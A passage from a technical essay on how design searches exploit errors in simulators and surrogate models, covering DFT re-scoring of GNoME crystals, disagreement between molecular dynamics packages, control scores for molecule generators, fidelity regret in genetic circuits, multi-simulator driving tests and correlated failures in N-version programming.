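The first step is easy to skip because DFT relaxation can turn a false structure into a good one. Someone who reports only the final energy would then count a success even though the learned potential was wrong about the structure it proposed. Relaxation also normally stops at a nearby minimum, so it may miss a better arrangement elsewhere.

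A crystal with a low energy can still be unstable, because its atoms might have even lower energy as a mixture of other materials. Suppose the known compounds A₃B and AB₃ have formation energies of −600 and −800 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. An equal mixture of the two contains as much A as B and has an energy of −700 meV per atom. A new AB crystal at −720 would be stable by 20 meV per atom. Materials scientists call the set of lowest-energy combinations the convex hull, and a crystal's distance from it is the decomposition energy. If the calculated energy of the new crystal were 30 meV per atom too low, the crystal would actually be unstable.

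### GNoME's candidates in DFT

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes a large-scale use of this kind of re-check at Google DeepMind. Neural networks called GNoME predicted crystal energies and selected candidates for DFT. The hit rate was the share of these candidates that DFT found to be stable compared with the Materials Project, an existing catalogue.

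| Information given to the networks | Hit rate at the start | Hit rate after six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full crystal structure | Below 6% | Above 80% |
| Chemical formula only | Below 3% | 33% |

For the candidates chosen by formula, DFT was run on 100 random structures per formula. The DFT results from each round became training data for the next. The structural networks' average error fell from 21 to 11 meV per atom.

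The low initial hit rates do not show that more than 90% of the candidates exploited the network, because stable crystals are rare and the filter deliberately admitted candidates up to 50 meV per atom away from predicted stability to miss fewer of them. One step in the filter did favour energies that were too low, because Merchant and colleagues predicted each structure's energy at 20 volumes and kept the lowest value. This step also helped to correct for structures that they had not yet relaxed. They limited the effect of any one network's errors by training ten networks and using the median prediction.

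The number of hits also depended on which structures the candidates were compared with. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to earlier catalogues, but only 381,000 remained on the convex hull once the new structures were also compared with one another. Future discoveries could displace more of them, even if every DFT energy is correct.

### Re-scoring GNoME with another functional

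All the DFT calculations in the search used a functional called PBE, so they could not reveal errors in PBE itself. Merchant and colleagues therefore re-scored part of the results with r²SCAN, a more accurate and more expensive functional, to test whether the search had overfitted the simulation settings:

| Materials | Still stable with r²SCAN |
|---|---|
| GNoME crystals with two or three elements | 84% |
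| Materials Project comparison | 90% |
| GNoME crystals with four elements | 86.8% |

The Materials Project figure serves as a control. About 10% of its materials also lost their stability, so most of the 16% loss among GNoME's two- and three-element crystals could come from the change of functional. The other 6 percentage points might reflect PBE errors that were selected for in the search, but they could also come from differences in chemistry. A better control would match each GNoME crystal with an older one that was stable by the same margin under PBE, because a small change in the calculated energies can make a crystal unstable if it is only 1 meV below its competitors.

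The tester has to recalculate the competing materials along with the candidate, because a new functional changes their energies too. In the earlier example, if the new functional lowered all three energies by 50 meV per atom, the AB crystal would still be stable by 20. If it lowered only the energy of AB₃ by 50, the mixture's energy would fall to −725 and the AB crystal would become unstable by 5.

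r²SCAN is also a smaller step up for this purpose than its general accuracy suggests. In *Testing the r2SCAN Density Functional for the Thermodynamic Stability of Solids*, which covered more than 1,000 solids, moving from PBE's class of functional to r²SCAN's reduced the average error in formation energy by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. The improvement in decomposition energy, which determines stability, was smaller.

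Each r²SCAN calculation began with a PBE relaxation, so it mostly tested whether the structure from PBE was still stable. Neither functional's stability test included temperature effects or showed that the material could be made. The strongest support was that 736 of the structures matched crystals that experimenters had made independently. Running PBE in a different DFT program would have tested the code but not the functional. "Which exploits survive, and what a pass is worth" covers such comparisons, along with faulty structure databases.

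### Differences between molecular dynamics packages

Free-energy calculations can run in several packages, including AMBER, GROMACS and CHARMM. Re-scoring the top-scoring molecule in another package can expose a coding fault or an unsuitable integration setting. To interpret a drop in its score, the tester needs to know how much the two packages normally differ for the same molecule and force field.

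Different molecular dynamics packages compute nearly the same energies for a single fixed arrangement of atoms. *Lessons learned from comparing molecular dynamics engines on the SAMPL5 dataset*, by Shirts and colleagues, converted the same AMBER input files for GROMACS, LAMMPS, DESMOND and CHARMM. With reasonable cutoff settings, every energy component agreed to better than 0.1%, and usually to better than 0.01%. An important source of the remaining differences was that the packages used slightly different values of Coulomb's constant, which sets the strength of electrical forces.

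Free energies can differ much more, because they also depend on how each package moves the atoms, controls temperature and pressure, and turns one molecule into another. *Blinded predictions of distribution coefficients in the SAMPL5 challenge* compared predictions of how molecules divide between water and cyclohexane, an oily liquid. SOMD and GROMACS used the same input files, but their predictions differed by 0.85 log units on average. That is a factor of seven in the concentration ratio, or about 1.2 kcal/mol.

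Three molecules differed by much more:

| Molecule | SOMD (log units) | GROMACS (log units) |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 7.9 ± 1.2 | 1.21 ± 0.09 |
| 17 | 3.7 ± 0.9 | 6.25 ± 0.04 |
| 82 | 3.6 ± 0.1 | 6.56 ± 0.05 |

For molecule 82, the packages disagreed by about 3 log units, even though the reported uncertainty in each was 0.1 or less. Repeating a calculation in one package therefore doesn't show how far its result may be from another package's. These molecules had not been optimized for a high score in either package, so a drop of this size when a design is re-scored in another package is not proof of an exploit.

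The disagreement is also large compared with the differences that matter to drug designers. Competing drug candidates may differ by less than 0.5 kcal/mol, a factor of about 2.3 in binding strength. *Reproducibility of Free Energy Calculations Across Different Molecular Simulation Software* (Loeffler, Bosisio and colleagues, 2018) compared AMBER, CHARMM, GROMACS and SOMD, and found that even within AMBER 16, some calculations were inconsistent with one another.

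Careful porting can bring packages' results much closer together. *Force Fields and Simulation Engines* describes moving two AMBER force fields to GROMACS. With the newer force field, each package ran ten 10-microsecond simulations of the protein ubiquitin. This comparison checked the implementation, and the two packages gave closely overlapping energy profiles for the protein's opening and closing motion. Switching to the older force field within GROMACS tested the physical model and changed the profile strongly.

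In *Alchemical Free Energy Estimators and Molecular Dynamics Engines*, Wade, Bhati and colleagues (2022) simulated 54 changes from one ligand to another in three simulation packages, then estimated free energy from the simulated motion with two formulas. This design can separate the effect of the formula from that of the package.

A tester can apply these findings in the following order:

1. Compare the energies of one fixed arrangement of atoms, component by component, and correct any differences in constants or cutoffs.
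2. Check that the atoms' kinetic energies have the right spread for the chosen temperature in both packages. *Achieving Reproducibility and Replicability of Molecular Dynamics and Monte Carlo Simulations* did this in its comparison of six programs. Three of them used Monte Carlo sampling, which has no time step, so agreement with them is evidence against a time-step error.
3. Run ordinary molecules similar to the winner in both packages, and set the pass mark from the scatter in their scores.

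If the scores of ordinary molecules differ between packages with a standard deviation of 1 kcal/mol, re-scoring can't meaningfully confirm or refute a winner's lead of 0.5 kcal/mol.

### The dispute over control scores

Chemists also use programs that design new molecules to maximize a predicted activity. The prediction often comes from a surrogate model trained on laboratory measurements, and the programs may exploit that model's errors. Renz and colleagues proposed a way to detect this in 2019, in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*. The review *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* still lists such exploitation as a risk.

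They randomly divided a set of measured molecules into two halves and trained three predictors of the same type, known as random forests. A random forest consists of many decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that classify a molecule as active:

- The optimization score came from a predictor trained on the first half, and the search maximized this score.
- The model control score came from a predictor trained on the same half with a different random seed.
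- The data control score came from a predictor trained on the second half.

As the search progressed, the optimization score rose, but the control scores lagged behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting peculiarities of one predictor or its training data. They suggested stopping the search when the control scores no longer rose.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, questioned the assumption behind this conclusion that ordinary molecules with a high optimization score also have high control scores. A gap between the scores suggests that the search caused it only if this assumption holds. To test the assumption, they set aside 10% of each dataset before training any predictor, then added similar molecules to get smoother estimates.

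The predictors already disagreed on these molecules. Among those with the highest optimization scores, the average gap between the optimization and data control scores was about 0.3 in all three datasets. For one target, EGFR, molecules with optimization scores between 0.5 and 0.6 had data control scores below 0.2. The small datasets help explain this disagreement. The EGFR set contained 842 molecules, only 40 of them active, so after the split each half had about 18 active molecules for training.

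Langevin and colleagues then estimated what control scores to expect during the search. For each generated molecule, they drew control scores from ordinary molecules with a similar optimization score and calculated an interval that would contain 95% of them. The observed control scores never fell below this interval. They concluded that the original disagreement could explain the gap, but acknowledged that this did not rule out exploitation by the search.

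Their test is lenient because it compares average scores over many generated molecules with an interval for individual molecules, which is much wider than the interval for an average. Suppose ordinary molecules have control scores averaging 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so that 95% lie between about 0.10 and 0.50. The average of 100 such molecules would have a standard error of only 0.01. An average of 0.15 would therefore be 15 standard errors below the control mean and still lie inside the interval.

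The estimate also requires ordinary molecules with optimization scores as high as those of the generated ones. The EGFR comparison had no ordinary molecules that scored above about 0.6, so it provides little evidence about generated molecules that score higher.

In a second experiment, Langevin and colleagues built two tasks on which the predictors agreed from the start. For one, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. For the other, they used more trees and required each tree's final groups to contain at least three molecules. The large gap between the optimization and control scores no longer appeared during the search.

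This supports their explanation, but the experiment also changed the starting molecules. The original searches began with a random sample from a large chemical database, while the new ones began with molecules set aside from the same dataset. Pairing similar molecules may also have made the predictors share more errors, because both halves then contained nearly the same chemistry. In that case, the gap would shrink even if the search exploited those errors.

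The two groups disagree mainly about the cause. Renz and colleagues blamed the way the search exploited the predictor, while Langevin and colleagues blamed predictors that had learned too little from the data. Either way, a low control score is a warning to anyone deciding whether to make a particular molecule. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because stopping the search early will not fix a predictor that is unreliable on ordinary molecules.

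### Controls with the same source score

The line fitted to ordinary designs, described earlier for setting a pass mark, already allows for this kind of disagreement between predictors. If enough ordinary molecules reach the winner's source score, a more direct measure is:

excess drop = average checking score of ordinary molecules − average checking score of generated molecules

A drop in score suggests an exploit only if it is larger than the drop for ordinary molecules with the same optimization score. Suppose that generated molecules average 0.55 on the optimization score and 0.18 on the data control score, a drop of 0.37. If ordinary molecules with an optimization score of 0.55 average 0.19 on the control, they drop by 0.36. The excess is only 0.01, and the predictors are the likely problem. If the ordinary molecules average 0.40 on the control, they drop by only 0.15. The excess is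 then 0.22, and the search has probably found errors that ordinary molecules don't trigger.

The ordinary molecules must not be in either predictor's training data. They don't need laboratory measurements, because this comparison tests only how closely the predictors agree. The tester should compare averages with averages and report how many ordinary molecules reached the winner's source score.

Even when the predictors agree, a molecule may not be useful. On the new tasks, the control scores rose along with the optimization score, but one of the generators Langevin and colleagues used produced molecules with repeated tetrazole rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, which they judged highly unlike drugs.

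## Using the second simulator during the search

Renz and colleagues advise stopping a molecule search when the control scores no longer rise, so their second predictor already influences the result. Many searches go further and score candidates with a second simulator during the search. This often produces better designs, but the second simulator's errors then affect which design is selected, so its score is no longer independent evidence about that design.

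### What the search gains and the check loses

Searches usually include a second simulator to reduce computation. *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a common method, in which the program explores the design space with fast simulations and reserves part of its computing budget for slower ones near the apparent optimum. *Reduced-Space Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization of Process Simulation Models* (2026) applied such a method to 12 objectives in industrial process design. The method matched or improved on the results of searches that used only the full simulator, with about 65–80% fewer runs of that simulator for the same total computation.

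The earlier example with 1,000 candidates shows what happens to the evidence. Suppose that simulators A, B and C have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a joint search picks the candidate with the highest average score in A and B:

| Search target | True quality | Score in A | Score in B | Score in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2.90 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Average of A and B | 3.06 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.06 |

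The joint search finds a slightly better design because averaging reduces the error, but A and B now both overrate the winner by 0.38 on average. A tester who compared only those two would see no fall in score. Re-testing the design in C, which the search never used, would reveal the overrating.

The search is harder to exploit if it ranks candidates by the lower of their two scores rather than by the average. If a bug in simulator A adds 10 points to a candidate's score there, the candidate's average rises by 5, which is usually still enough to win, but its lower score barely changes. Neither rule stops a candidate that exploits a bug present in both simulators.

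Re-testing policies in a simulator outside the search can also reverse their ranking. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, some policies trained in rebuilt neural simulators fell in every physics episode, yet their predicted returns were 3.79 to 5.13. A policy trained in the simulator that the original authors released had a predicted return of 2.07 but fell in only 10% of episodes.

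### Fidelity regret in genetic circuits

In *Fidelity Regret*, Flynn (2026) measured how much a search can lose by relying on a simulator that needs little computation. The designs were genetic circuits, sets of genes that make a cell carry out a logical operation, such as producing a protein only when two chemicals are both present. Each circuit consists of gates, which are genes that switch other genes off.

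The fast simulator predicts each gate's average output from a fitted curve. It scores a circuit by how far its lowest "on" output lies above its highest "off" output. Four slower or different calculations, called references, score other properties of the same circuit. Two include the variation between individual cells, one estimates how much the circuit slows the cell's growth, and one estimates the circuit's response time.

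Fidelity regret is the reference score lost by choosing the cheap simulator's favourite:

fidelity regret = best reference score of any design − reference score of the cheap simulator's favourite

normalized regret = fidelity regret / (best reference score − worst reference score)

If the reference scores range from 2 to 10 and the favourite gets 7, the regret is 3 and the normalized regret is 0.375. Fidelity regret compares a winner with the best available design, rather than with a control as retained gain does. Calculating fidelity regret exactly requires a reference score for every design, which is possible only in a small design space.

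Flynn scored 21,362 designs, each with three or four gates from one of five measured libraries that together cover three organisms. Across 72 combinations of library, circuit size, layout and reference, the mean normalized regret was 0.369, compared with an expected 0.541 for a random choice among valid designs. Regret was at least 0.5 in 25 combinations and zero in only 6.

The loss depended strongly on the reference:

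| Reference | Median normalized regret | Median percentile of the cheap simulator's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Signal quality across cells | 0.195 | 93 |
| Signal separation across cells | 0.241 | 94 |
| Effect on growth | 0.467 | 55 |

For growth, the faster simulator's top-ranked circuit was barely better than a random pick, which would have a median percentile of 50. This is expected because the faster simulator does not model the load a circuit places on the cell. In one yeast library, the mean regret was 0.113 for signal quality and 0.801 for growth.

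Most of the growth regret is therefore not evidence of an exploit, since a search using a perfect simulator of the circuit's output could select the same design. The signal-quality regret is closer to a test of simulator error, because the faster simulator and the signal-quality reference both measure the gap between "on" and "off" outputs.

Flynn calculated the references for complete circuits from measurements of individual gates, and nobody built and tested the chosen circuits for comparison. The calculation also evaluated each set of gates in only one order, whereas including every order would give 432,372 designs. When Flynn included every order for eight combinations, regret stayed positive but changed by 0.273 on average, and the most extreme value fell from 0.999 to 0.123. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to the larger design space.

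### When more search makes the result worse

Flynn then tested whether searches actually reach the designs with high regret. In one experiment, language models proposed circuits and the cheap simulator selected among them. Flynn scored the same selected circuits against two references, so only the reference differed:

| Reference | Regret with the least search | Regret with the most search | Regret of the cheap simulator's favourite |
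|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on growth | 0.558 | 0.674 | 0.771 |
| Signal separation | 0.313 | 0.199 | 0 |

With more search, the circuits moved closer to the design that the low-compute simulator scored highest. That design was poor for growth but the best possible for signal separation, so extra search was harmful in the first case and useful in the second, even though the proposals and the selection rule were identical. Re-checking a design from early in a search can therefore lead researchers to overestimate how good the final design will be.

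Flynn presents this control as separating the effect of a less faithful model from the effect of a different objective. The control does show that search alone does not cause the loss, but it cannot show how much of the regret comes from inaccurate simulation, because growth is a different objective from signal strength. It also covers only one three-gate circuit layout in one library.

The language models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude from late 2025, used without further training. When each model received the low-compute score and revised its proposals, average regret rose from 0.602 to 0.742 over five rounds. In an evolutionary version, where the models also received the scores, regret rose from 0.605 to 0.711 over four generations. With several proposals sampled without feedback and only the best kept, regret fell from 0.901 to 0.782 for Haiku 4.5 and stayed near 0.88 for Opus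 4.5. These values started high, so they had less room to increase.

Opus, the stronger optimizer, did slightly worse than Haiku when judged by the references. With the most search, Opus found the exact candidate that the low-compute simulator scored highest in 86.4% of runs, compared with 60.0% for Haiku, but its regret was 0.053 higher. The 95% interval for that difference is 0.001 to 0.105, so the evidence is weak. The third model, Sonnet 4.5, is not comparable because a length limit cut off about 80% of its proposals.

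Conventional optimizers also found poor circuits. Across 16 settings with 30 runs each, their circuits lost between 0.8 and 3.3 times as much growth score as the circuit that the faster simulator scored highest. A search that stops near the faster simulator's highest score can therefore return a circuit that scores worse in the reference simulator than the top-scoring one.

### Dividing the budget between simulators

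The simplest remedy is to let the cheap simulator produce a shortlist, re-score it with the reference and keep the best. Flynn tested this with 34% of the budget reserved for re-scoring, in 360 combinations of circuit problem, reference and budget. The table gives the excess regret, which is the regret above the lowest achievable in each combination:

| Reference | Cheap simulator only | 34% of the budget for re-scoring |
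|---|---|---|
| Signal quality | 0.170 | 0.004 |
| Signal separation | 0.189 | 0.002 |
| Effect on growth | 0.447 | 0.014 |
| Response time | 0.363 | 0.038 |
| All combinations | 0.305 | 0.016 |

Re-scoring beat using the faster simulator alone in 330 of the 360 combinations. Spending the whole budget on the reference simulator gave an average excess regret of 0.034, about twice that of re-scoring. But re-scoring beat that method in only 161 combinations, tied in 37 and lost in 162, so its lower average comes from avoiding large losses.

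Flynn chose the 34% share using the same 360 combinations, so the result is optimistic. The share is a reasonable first guess for another problem, but the best value depends on the relative amounts of computation each type of calculation needs. In Flynn's cost model, one signal-quality calculation takes as much computation as 67 low-compute ones, and one growth calculation takes as much as 2.2.

In a test on the yeast library with a fixed budget, a search that used only the growth reference recovered 94% of the growth score lost by choosing the fast simulator's top-ranked circuit. The same budget allowed only about 32 signal-quality calculations. A search that used only the signal-quality reference produced circuits much worse than the fast simulator's top-ranked circuit, because the optimizers could not move beyond their starting designs.

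The order of the simulators also affected the result. Finishing the search in the faster simulator can undo improvements made with the reference simulator. When the search for low growth burden began with the faster simulator and switched to the reference after a quarter of the budget, it recovered 89% of the loss. When it used the reference for the first half of the budget and the faster simulator for the second, it recovered 17%.

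Substitutes that needed less computation than the reference simulator were less reliable. One was a correction model that predicts the difference between the two simulators' scores. For signal quality, it explained 52% to 97% of the variation on randomly chosen test designs, but a median of only 21% on the designs that optimizers returned. Adding re-scored designs to the training data, as Yeh did with power modules, improves accuracy near those designs, but more must be added as the search moves to new ones.

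Flynn also varied the faster simulator's parameters and penalized designs whose scores were sensitive to them. The penalty lowered regret in 61 of 608 selections, raised it in 137 and left the rest unchanged. The spread of a design's scores was almost unrelated to its shortfall in the reference. Changing a simulator's parameters cannot show the effect of a process that the simulator leaves out.

Another option is to re-score a few leading designs in the second simulator at intervals and stop the search if the two simulators begin to rank them differently. This detected 14% to 68% of the problem cases at false-alarm rates of up to 20%, with alarm thresholds tuned on the same data. Flynn found that samples containing only leading designs underestimate regret, so a sample used to estimate regret should include other designs too.

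All these results assume that the reference simulator is correct. If it has its own errors, the best reference score among the re-scored designs is likely to be too high, as is the best score in any search.

### MultiSim's joint search for driving failures

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) used two simulators at every step of a search and kept a third for validation. Their program, MultiSim, looks for roads on which a lane-keeping system leaves its lane. Some of the failures it finds may come from simulator error, as in the pedestrian-warning tests by Borg and colleagues.

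MultiSim tests each candidate road in both simulators and measures the car's largest distance from the lane centre. Deviations above 2.2 metres count as failures. The search favours roads with large deviations in both simulators, a small difference between the two, and a shape unlike those of earlier roads. It reports a failure only if both simulators show one.

The experiments covered three lane-keeping systems and every pair from three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. To validate a failure, Sorokin and colleagues re-ran the road five times in each simulator that the search had not used, and the car had to fail every time:

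| Search method | Failures that held | Simulators used for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Joint search in two simulators | 70% | 1 |
| Separate searches, combined afterwards | 65% | 1 |
| Search in one simulator | 47% | 2 |

The comparison between 70% and 47% is biased towards joint search, because failures from a single-simulator search had to hold in two further simulators instead of one. If each failure independently had a 69% chance of holding in each simulator, 47% would hold in both. Real outcomes are unlikely to be independent, so the extra test probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could explain much of it. The comparison with separate searches is fairer and shows a difference of only 5 percentage points.

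Running each road in both simulators leaves time to test fewer roads, so a joint search can yield a higher share of valid failures without finding more of them. For one lane-keeping system, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best joint search.

The results varied widely between pairs. When the search used BeamNG and Donkey, the validation simulator, Udacity, reproduced 99% and 98% of the failures for two of the systems but only 26% for the third. Udacity's car could not steer as sharply as the cars in the other simulators. If cars leave the lane easily in Udacity, it will confirm many failures whether or not they are realistic. Sorokin and colleagues selected only failing roads for validation. Also running roads on which the car had stayed in its lane in both search simulators would show how often Udacity produces a failure anyway.

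### SimFusion's predictions of agreement

Running every candidate in both simulators takes a long time if one is slow. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a scenario would get the same verdict in a fast driving simulator as in a detailed one. The search runs only the fast simulator when the classifier is confident that the verdicts will match, and only the detailed one otherwise.

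Sorokin and colleagues first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators. The pass-or-fail results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner. These rates are less reassuring than they look, because nearly all the matches were scenarios that passed in both simulators. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both.

The agreement expected by chance can be calculated from the precision and recall figures in a footnote. The footnote's labels for the two systems appear to be swapped, because the figures match the reported agreement rates only when the labels are exchanged. If the fast and detailed simulators had the same failure rates but their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on about 77.5% of the Autoware scenarios and 67% of the FrenetiX scenarios. Overall, then, the fast simulators' verdicts were almost no help in predicting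 which scenarios would fail in the detailed ones. The footnote and the main text also conflict on whether the fast simulators more often missed failures or reported false ones, but this does not affect the calculation.

The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.87 for emergency braking and 0.86 for another car cutting in, both with Autoware, and 0.75 for lane changes with FrenetiX. At the measured agreement rates, always predicting agreement would score about 0.88 for Autoware and 0.77 for FrenetiX. Better evidence that the classifiers helped is that using them found 17% more failures for Autoware and 22% more for FrenetiX than choosing randomly between the simulators.

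The table gives the average number of failures per run that the detailed simulator confirmed. The surrogate method predicted the score of each scenario and ran the detailed simulator only when the prediction was uncertain:

| Search method | Emergency braking | Cutting in | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Surrogate | 164 | 88 | 37 |
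| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator, but it missed some. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and re-ran them in the detailed one, where 20% of the emergency braking scenarios and 16% of the FrenetiX scenarios failed.

SimFusion used the same detailed simulator to guide the search and to confirm its results. This suits its purpose of finding failures in a chosen simulator with less computation. However, this confirmation is not independent evidence that the failures would occur in another detailed simulator or on a road, and a scenario that exploits an error in the detailed simulator would count as confirmed.

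### Keeping one simulator out of the search

A search can use several simulators and still have an independent check if the team reserves another for the end. Lei and colleagues did this when they trained humanoid policies in up to three simulators and tested them in MuJoCo. The following procedure applies the same idea to designs and policies:

1. Choose the held-out simulator before the search starts. It should differ from the others in the physics or code most likely to contain an exploitable error. A second program built on the same engine is a poor choice.
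2. Set aside its budget first. With 100 hours of computing time, a team might reserve 10 for the held-out check. A third of the remaining 90 hours would then go to re-scoring during the search, as a starting point based on Flynn's result.
3. Port the task and set the pass mark using control designs only. Nobody should run a candidate from the search in the held-out simulator at this stage.
4. Search with the other simulators, and finish in the one that best represents the quantity of interest. Keep a record of every simulator that influenced a choice, including a choice about when to stop.
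5. Freeze one winner and run it beside the controls in the held-out simulator. If the search was looking for failures, include scenarios that passed.
6. Report the result whether it is favourable or not, with the scores from all the simulators.

The pass mark needs adjusting after a joint search. In the example with simulators A, B and C, a winner without a bug is expected to keep 0.89 of its lead over the average design when re-tested in C (3.06/3.44), compared with 0.80 after a search in A alone. For a real problem, the line fitted to ordinary designs should use the search's combined score instead of the source score.

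The metric must cover the whole task. In the legged-robot audit, policies trained in the two most heavily damaged versions of the learned simulator never fell in the physics model, because they stood still regardless of their commands. A held-out check that counted only falls would have rated them perfect. Their average returns in the physics model ranked third and fourth out of nine, and only a separate score for walking exposed the problem.

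If the winning design or policy fails in the held-out simulator and the team changes the search in response, that simulator begins to influence the search. One such round reveals little about the simulator's errors, but after several rounds the team needs a new simulator or a physical measurement for the final check. A team with only two simulators must choose at the start whether to keep the second for the final check or use it in the search and rely on a physical test for independent evidence.

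## Which exploits survive, and what a pass is worth

Keeping a simulator out of the search prevents selection from inflating the scores it gives, but that simulator can still share an error with the ones used in the search. It may call the same software library, read the same input file or leave out the same physics. A design that exploits the shared error then scores well in every simulator.

### Seven kinds of exploit against four re-checks

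The table shows which re-checks should expose each kind of exploit. A re-check exposes an exploit if the optimized result loses clearly more of its lead than one that used no exploit would. The table assumes that the tester ran a control and made no porting errors.

| Exploited fault | Smaller steps or finer mesh | Changed parameters or settings | Second engine | Higher-fidelity solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
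| Integration or mesh error | Yes: the error shrinks | Sometimes: the error may depend on the changed value | Usually: the integrator or mesh differs | Usually, if its own mesh is fine enough |
| Engine-specific contact error | Sometimes: part of the error may not depend on the step | Yes, if the tester changes the setting behind it | Usually: the contact equations differ | Usually, if it models contact in more detail |
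| Shared code or training data | Rarely: the same code runs again | Rarely: most settings leave the faulty part in use | No, if both engines use the shared part | Only if it avoids the shared part |
| Wrong inputs | No: the score converges, but for the wrong object | Only if the tester varies the wrong input | No, if the tester copies the input file | No, if the tester copies the input file |
| Physics missing from both simulators | No: the equations stay the same | No: an absent effect has no parameter to vary | No: neither engine calculates the effect | Only if this solver adds the effect |
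| Loophole in the objective | No: the behaviour is physically possible | Rarely: the loophole usually remains open | No: the same score rewards the same behaviour | No: the same score rewards the same behaviour |
| Exploit found by searching both simulators | Only if both errors come from coarse steps | Only if the change affects both errors | No in the searched engines, perhaps in another | Only if the search did not use it and it lacks the error |

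Reducing the step size exposes some contact errors, but others, such as the lift-off in MuJoCo, remain at any step size. Exploits of missing physics can survive even a wide range of parameter changes, as with the circuit simulator that left out the load on the cell's growth.

Input errors survive re-testing because testers usually give both engines the same robot description or crystal structure, so they can tell whether the engine caused a difference. To find these errors, someone has to rebuild the input from the original drawings or measurements.

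A loophole in the objective, like the one behind Sims's falling creatures, survives re-testing because the simulators model the behaviour correctly. Watching a recording, or scoring the result with a metric that the search did not maximize, is more likely to expose it.

After a search in two simulators, running the winner again in either one just reproduces the score that selected it.

How much the shared-error rows matter depends on how often separately developed programs go wrong together. Software engineers have measured this directly.

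### Programs written separately that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and a safety-critical system acts on the majority answer. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

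Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

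Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened in about 126 cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written at different universities also failed together. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed in all of those cases. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values was wrong, so two programs that failed together may have given different wrong answers. Comparing their outputs could still have exposed some of those failures.

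Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees.

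About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove the faults found in only one program and leave the subtle ones that many programmers make. If that also holds for physics engines, the bugs left in two mature engines are more likely to be shared than the ones their developers have already fixed.

A second program was still a good check on average. Across the 18,962 individual failures, another program chosen at random had about a 1.8% chance of failing in the same case, so it would have exposed about 98% of them. That 1.8% is still 26 times the average failure rate, so multiplying the two programs' failure rates would badly underestimate the risk that both fail. These cases were also random, whereas an optimizer that needs a high score from both programs would search for the rare cases in which both are wrong.

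The experiment covered one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other problems. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can show that versions fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

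The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions of a program much less expensive, so people are experimenting with N-version programming again. If one model writes two simulators from the same specification, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

### Agreement between DFT codes

Two programs can be free of coding faults and still share an error because they solve the same approximate equations. DFT is a clear example because researchers have measured both kinds of error.

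In 2016 Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, in *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids*, compared 40 methods from 15 codes. All of them used PBE, the functional from the GNoME search, to calculate how the energy of 71 elemental crystals changes with volume. For each crystal, the comparison lines up the lowest points of two codes' energy curves and measures the typical gap between them:

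Δ = √(average of (energy in code A − energy in code B)²)

The average covers volumes within 6% of equilibrium, and the overall figure is the mean Δ of the 71 crystals. The most exact codes, which calculate every electron explicitly, differed by at most 1 meV per atom. Older approximations differed more. In one code, the difference from the exact codes fell from 6.5 meV with 1998 atomic data to 0.7 meV with 2015 data. The comparison therefore exposes faults in the implementation.

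Comparing codes that all use PBE can't expose an error in PBE itself. On the same scale, PBE differs from experiment by 23.5 meV per atom, according to *How Accurate Are Different DFT Codes?* (2014) from NSC, a Swedish supercomputer centre. That is more than 20 times the largest difference between the exact codes. As Lejaeghere and colleagues point out, codes that use the same functional have the same accuracy by definition, so agreement among all 15 would give no information about PBE's error.

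Whether a search can exploit this error depends on how much it varies between candidates. *Error estimates for solid-state density-functional theory predictions* (Lejaeghere, Van Speybroeck and colleagues, 2014) found that PBE overestimates the volume of ordinary crystals by 3.6% on average.

Graphite's layers are held together by dispersion, a weak attraction that PBE does not describe. Even after a correction for the average bias, the calculated volume of graphite was off by 39%, compared with 2% for diamond. A search for bulky or easily compressed forms of carbon would therefore tend to favour layered structures, and a re-check in any other code that used plain PBE would confirm the result.

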